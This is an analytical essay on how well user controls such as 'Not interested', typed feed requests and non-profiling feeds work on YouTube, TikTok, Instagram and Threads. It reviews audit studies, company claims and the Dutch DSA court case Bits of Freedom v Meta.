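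After an account had used "Don't recommend channel", nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels it had not blocked. "Not interested" removed the rejected channels and most of the similar ones, so it was better for removing a subject, even though its label is vaguer. A user who keeps seeing war footage could block the channel if the unwanted videos come from one broadcaster, or use "Not interested" to see less about the war.

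Deleting videos from the history also worked well. The test accounts had watched 40 videos and made 40 deletions, which should have left their histories almost empty. A real user who emptied her history would lose everything the recommender had learned about her other interests, a drawback the test accounts did not face. Deletion also did not always work. Antitheism still took up 24% of the home page, more than double its 11% share before the accounts had watched anything. That is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that deleted videos stop influencing recommendations, but it amounts to 12 videos on one topic, so chance could explain much of it.

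### Recommendations beside a playing video

None of the methods significantly reduced the topic's share of the sidebar. With "Not interested", the share fell by an average of 9%, compared with 2% in the control group. It stayed at 44% for the political left and rose from 40% to 48% for antitheism.

The way Liu and colleagues measured the sidebar explains much of this. They opened the same video each time, one about the unwanted topic. Beside the videos on the political left, 41% of recommendations were on the topic before the accounts had any history, and 42% were after 40 videos. The video on the screen evidently affected the sidebar much more than the account's history did.

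In an earlier audit of conspiracy videos on YouTube, Matus Tomlein and colleagues did find that the sidebar improved. But they first measured it beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory and then beside a video debunking that theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that the change of video may have produced the improvement. They advise people not to expect any of the controls to clear the sidebar while they are still watching the topic. No one has tested whether a rejection affects the sidebar beside an unrelated video.

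### Cloning accounts on TikTok

TikTok's "Not interested" button is harder to find than YouTube's. Users reach it through the Share menu or by pressing and holding the video. Someone who wants to reject a video has little reason to look under "Share", and the long press has no visible label. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Levi Kaplan and four colleagues at Northeastern bypassed this barrier by using software to press the button, and examined how TikTok responded.

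They tested the mobile app, which most people use, on simulated Android phones. Earlier researchers had mostly used TikTok's website, which may be a poor place to test buttons. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated some of those website tests and then asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts. The viewing records were almost complete, but most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing. If TikTok never recorded them, its recommender could hardly have responded to them.

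A fair comparison between pressing the button and skipping a video requires accounts with the same viewing history. This is difficult on TikTok because two new accounts soon receive different videos, even if they behave identically. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. This gave the new account the same viewing history, although it had not watched anything.

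To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then requested each account's next 200 recommendations in a way that did not count as viewing. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history did. The clones' feeds were not identical because TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

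The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos each.

1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos on the "For You" feed. It watched every video on the topic in full and skipped the rest within two seconds.
2. Clones of that account signalled that they had lost interest. Half of them watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not interested". The others skipped every video.
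3. Some accounts carried on as before. Others went back to watching videos on the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the first phase once for each topic and the other two phases five times. They used ChatGPT to classify each video as on or off topic based on its description, hashtags and similar text. ChatGPT's labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time but missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably a little low.

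### "Not interested" compared with skipping

TikTok adapted quickly to the accounts' interests. In the first phase, videos on an account's topic made up 44.5% of its feed for cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. An account that skipped every video got 8.5% cooking videos and 1.5% for each of the other topics.

In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share for accounts with no history.

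About ten presses of the button per account were also enough to bring cooking down to roughly its ordinary level. The two accounts that used the button saw 19 cooking videos between them in 400 recommendations and pressed it once for each.

The table shows the results of the main experiment's fifteen runs. A topic counted as "returned" if an account that resumed watching it received significantly more of it than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

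| Topic | "Not interested" reduced it more than skipping | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 10 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

In the five runs where the button did not beat skipping, the two methods worked about equally well. Swiping past unwanted videos therefore does help people steer their feeds, though usually less than the button would.

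The comparison probably understated the effect of the "Not interested" button. The accounts that pressed it had first watched the video, which signals interest to TikTok, while the accounts that skipped the video signaled only disinterest. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching shaped TikTok's recommendations more than following or liking did. Pressing the button as soon as a video appears might work better, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

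Real users can send the same mixed signal, however. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on reducing unwanted recommendations, examined KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. It found that people sometimes flagged videos as unwanted after watching them for a long time. Our user may well watch most of a war clip before she decides she doesn't want another.

### When a rejected topic returns

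Rejecting a topic with the "Not interested" button had a more lasting effect than skipping it. After the accounts resumed watching, the topic returned in a third of the runs that used the button and nearly three-quarters of the runs that relied on skipping.

These counts leave out smaller increases because Kaplan and colleagues used a strict test. If the account that kept rejecting cooking saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account had to see at least 25 for the difference to count. But their test treats each video as an independent observation, even though a recommendation depends on how the account responded to earlier videos. That makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The contrast between 5 and 11 runs is better evidence than the result of any single run.

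Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) describes rejected topics as reappearing within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But the accounts also began watching every video on the topic in full, so the experiment can't show whether a rejection wears off by itself. Testing that would require accounts that stop pressing the button and give no new sign of interest, perhaps by staying idle for a few weeks.

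It isn't obviously wrong for a recommender to bring back cooking videos when someone starts watching them again. But a person who is trying to give up gambling and watches one betting video in a weak moment would want her earlier decision to count for more than her latest behaviour, and "Not interested" gives her no way to say so. Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse" partly for this reason.

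Sports betting returned least often, possibly in part because TikTok restricts gambling content more closely than cooking. A simpler possibility is that accounts had few chances to resume watching betting videos, because the ordinary feed contained few of them.

The experiment supports the weaker of two promises TikTok has made about the button, but not the stronger. In a post about the feed's controls, TikTok (2019) said that users who pressed it would be "shown less of that sort of video", and this happened in every run. A TikTok leaflet hosted by Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, *Control your scroll*, says that similar videos, topics or trends "won't be recommended to you", but some cooking videos still appeared while the accounts were rejecting them.

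### Why the results differ from Mozilla's

On YouTube, "Not interested" removed 88% of a topic from the test accounts' home pages but prevented only 11% of bad recommendations for Mozilla's volunteers. The gap was much smaller for some other controls.

| YouTube control | Removed from test accounts' home pages | Prevented for Mozilla's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Removal from watch history | 77% | 29% |
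| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| "Dislike" | 30% (recommended video) or 45% (watched video) | 12% |

Mozilla compared each group with a control group, whereas the 88% figure compares the same accounts before and after. This difference in calculation doesn't explain the gap between the results. Using Mozilla's approach and comparing the final home pages with those of the control accounts gives a 90% reduction (3.5% of recommendations were on the topic with "Not interested", against 34% without). The explanation must lie in how people and test accounts used the buttons, where the recommendations appeared, what the researchers counted or how much history the accounts had.

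The test accounts could reject one topic up to 40 times in a single session, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected an average of five videos each, across all subjects, over several months. If every click reduces a topic by the same proportion and 40 clicks remove 88% of it, each click removes about 5% of what is left (1 − 0.12^(1/40) ≈ 0.05). Two clicks would then remove about 10%, and five would remove about 23%. A volunteer who rejected one or two videos on a topic would therefore see about the effect that Mozilla measured.

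Repetition alone could therefore account for the whole gap, but the published data can't confirm this because Liu and colleagues recorded the home page only before and after the 40 attempts. The accounts also clicked only when they found a video from a listed channel, so they probably clicked fewer than 40 times, and the early clicks may have had most of the effect. Recording the home page after every click would show whether repetition explains the gap.

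Mozilla's main figure covers recommendations both on the home page and in the sidebar, and Liu and colleagues found almost no effect in the sidebar. In their data, recommendations on the topic fell from 117 to 69 across the two places combined. This is a 41% reduction, less than half the 88% found on the home page alone.

But Mozilla also reported results for the two places separately, and the controls were only slightly more effective on the home page. Location therefore explains at most part of the gap, because if it were the main explanation, Mozilla's home-page result should have been far better than its overall result.

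Liu and colleagues counted every video from a channel on the topic, while Mozilla's assistants judged whether a later video was too similar to one the volunteer had rejected. Mozilla's measure therefore includes similarities between videos on different topics, such as two unrelated clips from the same presenter. Even so, if political videos nearly vanish from a home page, videos resembling a rejected political clip should become rare too, so the difference in measurement probably matters less than repetition. Researchers could check this by rerunning the YouTube experiment with Liu and colleagues' published code and applying Mozilla's similarity model to the results.

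**New and long-used accounts.** A test account had a history of only 40 viewings when it began rejecting videos. A volunteer who had used YouTube for years might have had thousands, and would keep adding to them, whereas the test accounts using "Not interested" watched nothing while they were removing a topic. These differences may help explain why the results differed. TikTok's behaviour lends some support to this, since renewed viewing sometimes undid a rejection there. Neither YouTube dataset is enough to test this explanation, because Liu and colleagues used only short histories and Mozilla did not report results by account age or activity. Researchers could test it with cloned accounts by giving them histories of 40, 400 and 4,000 videos and then making the same number of rejections on each.

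Fading over time is a weaker explanation. The test accounts' home pages were recorded immediately after the last click, so any later fading would have been missed. But Mozilla found no significant difference between a control's effect in the first week and its effect later.

The results for "Don't recommend channel" favour repetition over the other explanations. If the test accounts had done better mainly because they were new, or because of where Liu and colleagues looked, all the buttons should have appeared much more effective in their experiment. But the channel button had similar results in both studies, removing 49% in one and preventing 43% in the other. Repetition would explain this, because blocking a channel is a complete instruction the first time and repeating it only deals with other channels, while each further press of "Not interested" on one topic makes it clearer what the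 user objects to. However, the two percentages measure different things and could be close by accident, so they don't prove that repetition is the cause.

Based on both studies, pressing "Not interested" once will probably change little for our user. Her best chance of seeing fewer war clips is to reject every one that appears on her home page and avoid opening others. Kaplan likewise told Northeastern Global News that people should use TikTok's button, although it may not clear their feeds.

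### Artificial histories and changing systems

The test accounts behaved much more simply than real users. Each simulated a single interest, and the TikTok accounts never liked, shared or commented on a video or followed anyone. The accounts also did not switch to another topic after rejecting the first. A real user who gives up cooking videos might start watching gardening videos, which would push cooking out of her feed faster. She might also forget to reject some cooking videos, which would slow their removal.

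The fifteen TikTok runs cover only three viewing histories, because all five runs on each topic began with copies of the same history. The runs are good evidence that TikTok can respond differently to identical accounts, but they can't show how the response varies between a casual viewer of fitness videos and someone who has watched them every day for a year.

Seven topics across two platforms are also too few to support a general rule. The four YouTube topics were all political or religious, and political left videos were much harder to remove from recommendations than alt-right videos. Liu and colleagues suggest that a topic's popularity on the platform affects how easily it can be removed. Footage from the first weeks of a war, when nearly every news channel is showing it, might be harder to remove than anything they tested.

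Platforms may also treat accounts differently. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their tests and 15 more afterwards, and a suspected account may receive unusual recommendations before it is banned. Companies also test different versions of a feature on different users. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), a lawsuit in New York alleges that in such experiments TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that did not work, which TikTok disputes. Tests with only a handful of accounts could easily miss a version that only some users receive.

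The results also become outdated quickly. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the earlier TikTok tests about three years later, watching a video had replaced following its creator as the strongest influence on the feed. Their conclusions also depended on the measure they used and on small differences in how the accounts behaved. TikTok's recommender may have changed again since Kaplan and colleagues tested it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a new joint venture running TikTok in the United States would retrain the recommendation algorithms on American data.

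## Company explanations and newer feed-control tools

Since late 2025, Instagram, Threads (Meta's text-based app) and YouTube have introduced tools that let people describe in their own words what they want to see. Mozilla, Liu and colleagues, and the Northeastern team ran their experiments before these tools existed, so most of the evidence about the tools comes from the companies.

A company's announcement or help page is good evidence of a tool's existence, where to find it and what the company promises. It seldom includes data on how many people use the tool or how well it works. For example, Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) gives the number of monthly users but not how many had ever asked the app to change their feed. Meta's *User Control* describes a dozen ways to shape a feed across Facebook, Instagram and Threads but also gives no usage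 figures.

Announcements of future tools are even weaker evidence. In September 2025, Elon Musk promised that by December users of X would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok (Leech, *How to train your algorithm*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more cautious about ideas he previewed in June 2026, warning that some "might not work" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

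### How the newer tools operate

Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can remove topics, add new ones, or type in what they want to see more or less of. The tool launched in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, and only in the United States, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, and is now available worldwide in English. A change in one of these places applies to all three.

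Threads has two similar tools. Meta introduced the first, Dear Algo, in February (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). A user writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same adjustment. Your Algo followed in June in five English-speaking countries. It keeps requests private and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days.

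TikTok's Manage Topics, launched in 2024, is less flexible. It has a slider for each of a fixed set of subjects, such as sports, travel and current affairs, according to *Social media's next evolution*, a TechCrunch overview republished by Ammon News. In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that also catch related words, so someone who filters out "remodeling" also sees less about "renovation".

The table compares these tools with YouTube's custom feeds. All five are proactive.

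| Tool | Where people use it | What it shows them | How long a choice lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | An icon at the top of Reels and Explore, or the settings | A list of topics, and labels on some recommended posts | No stated limit |
| Threads' Dear Algo | A public post | A note on posts that the request brought in | Three days |
| Threads' Your Algo | A hub shared with Dear Algo | A private list of requests | One, three or seven days |
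| TikTok's Manage Topics | The settings | Slider positions, and a description of each topic | No stated limit |
| YouTube's custom feeds | Beside the main feed | A separate feed for each request | Until 30 days pass without use |

Typed requests are most useful to people whose wishes don't fit a ready-made category. On TikTok, a user who wants less war footage could reduce "current affairs", but she would probably lose other news too. On Instagram, she can type a request for less war footage before the next clip appears. Meta's Hidden Words list also hides suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain words she has chosen.

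### Finding the tool and seeing what it did

Your Algorithm is only two taps from Instagram's home screen, one to open Reels and one on the icon. But the icon, a pair of lines with hearts, doesn't suggest a way to reject a topic. Instagram's instructions from June also tell people to go to Reels or Explore even if they want to correct the main feed.

Instagram seems to regard this as a problem. Mosseri's prototypes include a panel that opens when users drag the home screen down, and prompts that appear between Reels. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes the aim as moving the tool out of a buried setting. The consent-banner experiments suggest that moving it could help far more than removing a tap from the existing route to the setting.

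Feedback has improved too, though mainly for people who ask for more of something. Instagram can label a post recommended because of a listed interest with a note such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change her preferences. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that Threads adds a similar note to posts shown in response to a request. He also said that a feed should update soon after Threads approves the request, ideally within minutes.

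Someone who asks for less of a topic gets no label confirming that the request worked, because the app can't label posts it doesn't show. If a user asks Instagram for fewer war clips and sees two the next day, she can't tell whether it ignored her request or removed twenty others. Instagram could make this clear by showing her how many posts it withheld.

Dear Algo requests are public, which is a different drawback. A person recovering from an eating disorder or a gambling problem might not want to announce which posts she is trying to avoid. Your Algo does not require a public request.

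### Requests that expire

Meta presents Dear Algo as a tool for brief interests, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding spoilers for a series. At the tool's launch, 9to5Mac noted that users could delete a request but not extend it. Each request lasts three days, which is sensible for a basketball game but far too short for a user who wants to see less war footage for a year. She would have to make 122 requests, or 53 with the seven-day option in Your Algo.

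Your Algo lets people choose the duration, so the expiry isn't hidden and doesn't count as sneaking. Dear Algo's duration is fixed at three days, but Meta stated the limit when it launched the tool. The expiry still creates an unequal burden in both tools, because users must renew a stated preference to keep it, while the inferred profile stays in force without any effort from them.

The three-day limit is also a greater burden for users who want less of something than for those who want more. Hayes said that if people engage with many of the posts a request brings in, the main recommender should learn to keep showing them similar ones. A request for more podcasts can therefore become permanent through ordinary use. A request for fewer war clips has no obvious equivalent, since a user can't engage with posts she doesn't see. A few days without watching war clips might weaken the system's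 estimate of her interest, but Hayes described no mechanism that would turn her request into a lasting preference. He also said the three-day limit could change.

Your Algorithm may avoid this problem, as Instagram gives no expiry date for a choice. Guo and colleagues write that the system behind it gives explicit edits precedence, which is a reason to expect the edits to last. But they describe how Meta designed the system to behave, and only a test of real feeds could show whether an unwanted topic stays away.

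A reset, by contrast, clears all of the system's inferences at once but doesn't stop it from making the same ones again. Fortune (2024) reported that Instagram was testing a reset of Explore, Reels and the main feed, which also prompted users to review the accounts they followed. TikTok has a similar refresh. The Northeastern experiment showed that TikTok can quickly detect an interest from a new account's activity, so an old interest could return soon after a reset if the user lingers on a few clips.

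### What journalists and campaigners found

Scott's *Your 'Not Interested' Button Is Lying to Your Users* summarises a reporter's years of trying to remove weight-loss content from TikTok, mainly with the "Not Interested" button, for the news site Mashable. When she blocked one account that promoted weight-loss drugs, TikTok showed her another. She eventually found a weight management setting several taps into her profile, under "Other" in a menu of advertising topics. TikTok had set it to "No preference" and the broader topic of health and wellness to "Interested", although she had chosen neither. She changed the settings and waited the 48 hours TikTok said were needed. Months later, she was still seeing advertisements for the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

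Her experience is good evidence of a usability barrier, since even a determined reporter took a long time to find the relevant setting. It is weaker evidence about how the recommender responds. Advertisements and recommended videos have separate controls, so the Wegovy advertisements don't show that "Not Interested" failed. She also took screenshots of what she was trying to avoid, and TikTok may have treated the extra viewing time as interest.

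Scott concludes that the button changes only the score of a single video. The Northeastern experiment contradicts this, because pressing the button reduced recommendations across the whole topic in every run. Scott's account still shows that the button can work much less well for one person than it did on average in the experiment, particularly when the topic is popular with advertisers and creators.

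Instagram did better in the same test because the reporter's main feed there consisted largely of accounts she followed, which kept the problem manageable. Since this was due to the type of feed, the result is little evidence of how well Instagram's controls work.

A case from Facebook is harder to explain away. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* cites a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, about a user with health anxiety. She asked Facebook more than 100 times to reduce distressing medical content but kept receiving it. Meta promises that hiding a post will lead its systems to show fewer like it. Her requests may have had some effect, since there was no comparison account to show how much she would have seen without them. But 100 requests is well over twice the number that nearly cleared a topic from the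 YouTube test accounts' home pages.

All of this concerns older controls. A good test of Your Algorithm would give several accounts the same history, enter a topic under "less" on half of them, and compare their feeds for a month while all the accounts behaved identically.

### Whether better controls cost money

The most common explanation for poor controls is that platforms earn money from attention, and people who control their feeds might spend less time on the platform. The best evidence for this comes from Instagram itself. In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) reports that Mosseri told Australian journalists at a briefing that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. Leech quotes an earlier remark by Mosseri that when Instagram makes such a feed the default, "people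 use the app a lot less".

Suppose 2% of users choose the chronological feed and each of them then uses Instagram half as much as before. Total use falls by 1%. If a more prominent switch raises the share to 10%, total use falls by 5%. If Instagram makes the chronological feed the default and nobody changes it back, total use falls by 50%. A company that sells advertising therefore has a strong reason to keep the personalised default, and some reason not to make the switch more prominent.

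The 50% figure is an upper estimate with no published method, and Mosseri gave it while Australia was considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He had an interest in emphasising the drawbacks for users, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss to Instagram, except to show how little people like unranked feeds.

Constantin objects that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, so Mosseri was presenting their goal as a harm. This is a fair reply to the engagement figure, but it doesn't explain why satisfaction fell. Mosseri says it fell because brands and publishers take over a chronological feed. Constantin answers that they post so often because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it. Even if that is true, a user who switches to a chronological feed today still gets their posts.

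Some people certainly dislike the result. BriefTea's *Turning off Instagram's algorithm makes feed boring and empty* summarises an experiment by a Guardian writer who switched off the recommendations for a day. The feed ran out after about ten minutes and consisted mostly of self-promotion. One writer's day proves little, though it resembles the experience of the three Xiaohongshu users who turned personalisation back on. (Someone trying to spend less time on Instagram might regard a feed that ends after ten minutes as a success.)

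The commercial argument is much weaker for controls that adjust a personalised feed. Mozilla found no significant fall in viewing when it gave people an easier way to reject videos, and TechCrunch's overview describes the newer tools as a way for platforms to increase engagement.

If platforms follow their commercial interests, they should therefore promote tools that refine the profile and neglect feeds that don't use it. Instagram's recent behaviour fits this prediction. It is moving Your Algorithm closer to the home screen, while users, according to The Next Web, still ask for a chronological feed of people they follow, presumably wanting more than the separate one Instagram already has. But this behaviour would also make sense if Mosseri is right that people are less satisfied without recommendations. Measuring satisfaction only among people who chose the chronological feed, and could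 keep it without having to reselect it every day, would help separate the two explanations.

### Low use, technical limits and crowded menus

Companies might also neglect controls because few people use them, but poor design can itself cause low use. Mozilla's volunteers gave more than twice as much feedback when the button was easy to see. Threads users also showed some demand for control before they had a tool. According to Leech, people had been posting joking requests to the "Threads algo", which led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to announce a test of Dear Algo in December 2025.

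Tech and Social Cohesion argues that people do use controls that are intuitive. It cites *CTRL-Rec*, a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues in which people who typed requests felt more satisfied and more in control than people who had only menus or sliders. But the participants had already found the tool, so their satisfaction doesn't show how many others would look for it. It also doesn't show how well the requests worked. Platforms could settle whether people use controls by publishing how many users open one, how many change something and how many come back.

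Explicit feedback is sparse and ambiguous, so a recommender has good reason to respond cautiously to one press of "Not interested". That doesn't explain why a platform wouldn't tell users on screen what the button affects. A typed request also removes much of the ambiguity.

In a post reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Mosseri gave a technical explanation for the past lack of topic controls. He explained that a recommender places each item at a set of coordinates, with similar items close together. For example, a photo of an actor's outfit sits near a video about menswear by the actor's stylist, and both sit near the topic "men's fashion". Older systems could use these positions to recommend posts but could not describe them in words. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts, which gives Instagram a list to show users and lets it translate their requests into recommendations.

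This convincingly explains why Your Algorithm, with its detailed personal topics, didn't arrive ten years ago, but it doesn't excuse simpler faults. TikTok offered sliders for broad topics in 2024, and platforms don't need a language model to write a clear label, put a button where people can see it or remember which feed someone chose.

DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, doubt such explanations more generally. They point out that Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, then agreed to new features for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of nearly every US state. Legal pressure evidently changed what Meta was willing to build, though the changes may still have been costly or difficult. DiResta also has a stake in the argument, since she helped to create MySky, a customisable feed for the social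 network Bluesky.

Finally, menus become crowded because companies add controls more readily than they remove them. Our user could try to avoid war footage on Meta's apps with "Not interested", Hidden Words, the sensitive-content setting, the political-content setting, Your Algorithm or a 30-day pause on suggested posts. Each has a reasonable purpose, and the confusion of choosing among them may be unintentional. The clutter is avoidable, since Meta has begun to combine some of these controls, for example by putting both Threads tools in one hub.

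### What could prove intent

Superbloom's map of YouTube could not establish whether the confusing pages were intentional, because a company that neglects its menus can produce the same pages as one that wants to obstruct its users.

Mapping a platform's menus may add little evidence that it obstructs users deliberately, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of deliberate obstruction is 50% before anyone looks. If 90% of platforms that obstruct have tangled menus, and so do 60% of the others, finding them raises the chance only to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). An internal memo recording that managers moved a control because too many people were using it would be much stronger evidence. If such a memo would turn up at 10% of the platforms that obstruct and 0.1% of the others, finding one would raise the chance from 50% to 99%, while failing to find one would lower it only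 to 47%.

Records of design tests could be just as useful. Platforms routinely compare versions of a feature. If a platform tested two positions for a switch and kept the one that was harder to find because people watched more, the record would show what the platform knew and why it made that choice. Mosseri's remarks are limited evidence of this kind. They show that Instagram knew a chronological default reduced use. But choosing a default is different from hiding the alternative, and the remarks don't show that anyone made the switch hard to find in order to prevent that reduction.

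Lawsuits can make internal company records public. In the New York case against TikTok, for example, no outside inspection could have revealed the alleged placebo safety features, because they would have looked the same on screen as working ones. Even if the allegation is true, the court would need to learn why TikTok used them, since companies also use inactive versions of a feature to measure whether the real one works.

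Commercial incentives can also lead a company to neglect a confusing control without intending to hinder anyone. The company may know about the problem but never fix it because its teams earn bonuses for raising viewing time. If the design deters people from using the control, it would count as obstruction under Gray and colleagues' 2024 definition, but not under the 2018 one, which required intent.

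## Complaints, court rulings and legislation on access to feed controls

EU law often doesn't require outsiders to prove why a platform made a control hard to find, which they can rarely do. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform can break the rules because of its design's effect on users, whatever the designers intended. Campaigners have used the law to challenge Facebook, Instagram and YouTube over access to feeds that don't use profiling, and a Dutch court has ordered Meta to change two of its apps.

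### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. A platform that ranks both a home feed and a stream of short videos therefore needs such an option for each.

Article 27(3) requires a platform with several ways of ordering content to let users select and change their preferred one at any time. The switch must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the platform ranks the content. A switch for the home feed therefore belongs on the home feed or very near it, and one at the bottom of a settings menu would probably not comply.

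Article 25(1) prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair choices "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals are explanatory passages that precede the articles. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The DSA is closer to the 2024 definition of obstruction by Gray and colleagues than to their 2018 one, because it doesn't require proof of intent. A regulator that finds a switch five screens deep must still show that the design materially impaired people's choices, which leaves room for argument about how large the effect must be. The consent-banner experiments are useful because they measured effects of this kind.

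Articles 27(3) and 38 are easier to apply because an inspector can check whether an alternative feed exists and where the switch is without measuring users' decisions.

These duties do much more to help people leave a personalised feed than to help them correct one. Our user who is tired of war footage has a right to a feed that ignores her viewing history, but neither article requires the platform to show her fewer war clips after she presses "Not interested". Article 25 might apply to a misleading label on that button, though the Dutch lawsuit, a complaint about YouTube and two Irish investigations all concern non-profiling feeds.

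The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) in September. The EDPB advises platforms to present the feed options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling and honour their choices. While the non-profiling option is on, a platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile the user.

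If our user spends a month in a feed ordered by date, the platform should learn nothing new about her interests during that time. Unless it discards the old profile or gives it less weight, the war footage could return as soon as she switches back.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital-rights group that had commissioned Mohanlal's inspection, sued Meta in Amsterdam. It used a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was due to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, a commentary for the DSA Observatory, lists the group's four complaints:

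- Users could not reach the non-profiling feeds on Facebook and Instagram directly and easily.
- The apps returned users to the profiled feed when they started a new session or moved to another section.
- Users had no way to make a non-profiling choice permanent.
- The non-profiling feeds came with a different interface that lacked essential functions.

On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make two changes within two weeks. Meta had to preserve a user's choice of a non-profiling feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app or website. It also had to make that choice directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, in Instagram's Reels section, and on Facebook's home page and in its Reels section. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

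The court reasoned that selecting a non-profiling feed requires an active step, so someone who then moves to another part of the app hasn't decided to undo that choice. It also found that making people choose again every time they open the app didn't fit the wording of Article 27(3). It added that repeated choices lead to "choice fatigue" and infringe users' autonomy, contrary to Article 25. Consent-banner experiments give mixed evidence on whether repetition wears people down, but the court's reading of Article 27(3) doesn't depend on this effect.

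The court used Meta's own comment sections, where users could press "For you" or "Latest" directly, as a model of an accessible switch. This made it difficult to argue that Meta could not design such a switch.

### Meta's objections

Meta argued that any order should apply only until the elections, because the matter would no longer be urgent afterwards. It also argued that it could not comply within two weeks, because the order required radical changes that would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have left Meta with nothing to do, because the order would have expired long before the work was finished.

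Meta's estimate of how long the changes would take turned out to be too high. An appeal court suspended enforcement until 31 December 2025, implicitly accepting that two weeks was unrealistic. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the original ruling. Because of bugs and other technical problems, about 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March, still less than six months after the ruling.

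Meta also objected that the issue should be handled by the European Commission and European regulators, not by national courts. Fabbri considers this objection legally unsound because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the DSA. The objection does point to a practical weakness of the Dutch case, since the order protects only people in the Netherlands.

Meta introduced the changes only in the Netherlands. In their joint statement *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), Bits of Freedom and two other organisations complain that this leaves users in the rest of the EU with the old design. Once Meta had built a persistent choice for Dutch users, technical difficulty was no longer a convincing reason to withhold it from users elsewhere in the EU. Meta still disputed that the law required the change, and it had a commercial reason to limit it,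 since a Meta executive had said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed.

### The appeal

By the hearing on 26 January 2026, Meta had withdrawn four of its eight grounds of appeal, numbers 4 to 7, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) describes as the more fundamental ones. Meta therefore no longer contested in that appeal the finding that Facebook and Instagram had breached the DSA. It told the court that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings.

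The remaining grounds mainly concerned urgency and the two-week deadline. On 10 March the court rejected the arguments about urgency. It held that the claims were urgent by nature, even after the election period had ended, because they sought to stop an alleged continuing breach and to protect users' freedom to gather information. The court saw no need to rule again on the deadline, which the suspension had already dealt with.

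Supporters of both sides have read more into the episode than the judgment contains. Fabbri infers from Meta's focus on procedure that the company wanted to keep the non-profiling option "ineffective by design", and says Meta never addressed whether its controls were effective. But the grounds Meta withdrew had challenged the finding that it broke the law. A company may drop an argument for tactical reasons, such as saving it for a fuller trial, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of why Meta designed the feeds as it did.

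The joint statement quotes the appeal court as confirming Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". In the English version of the judgment that Bits of Freedom published, the corresponding passage describes claims aimed at stopping "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct". The court upheld the order, but it did not reconsider whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had stopped disputing that in the appeal. The finding of a breach therefore still rests on the provisional ruling from October.

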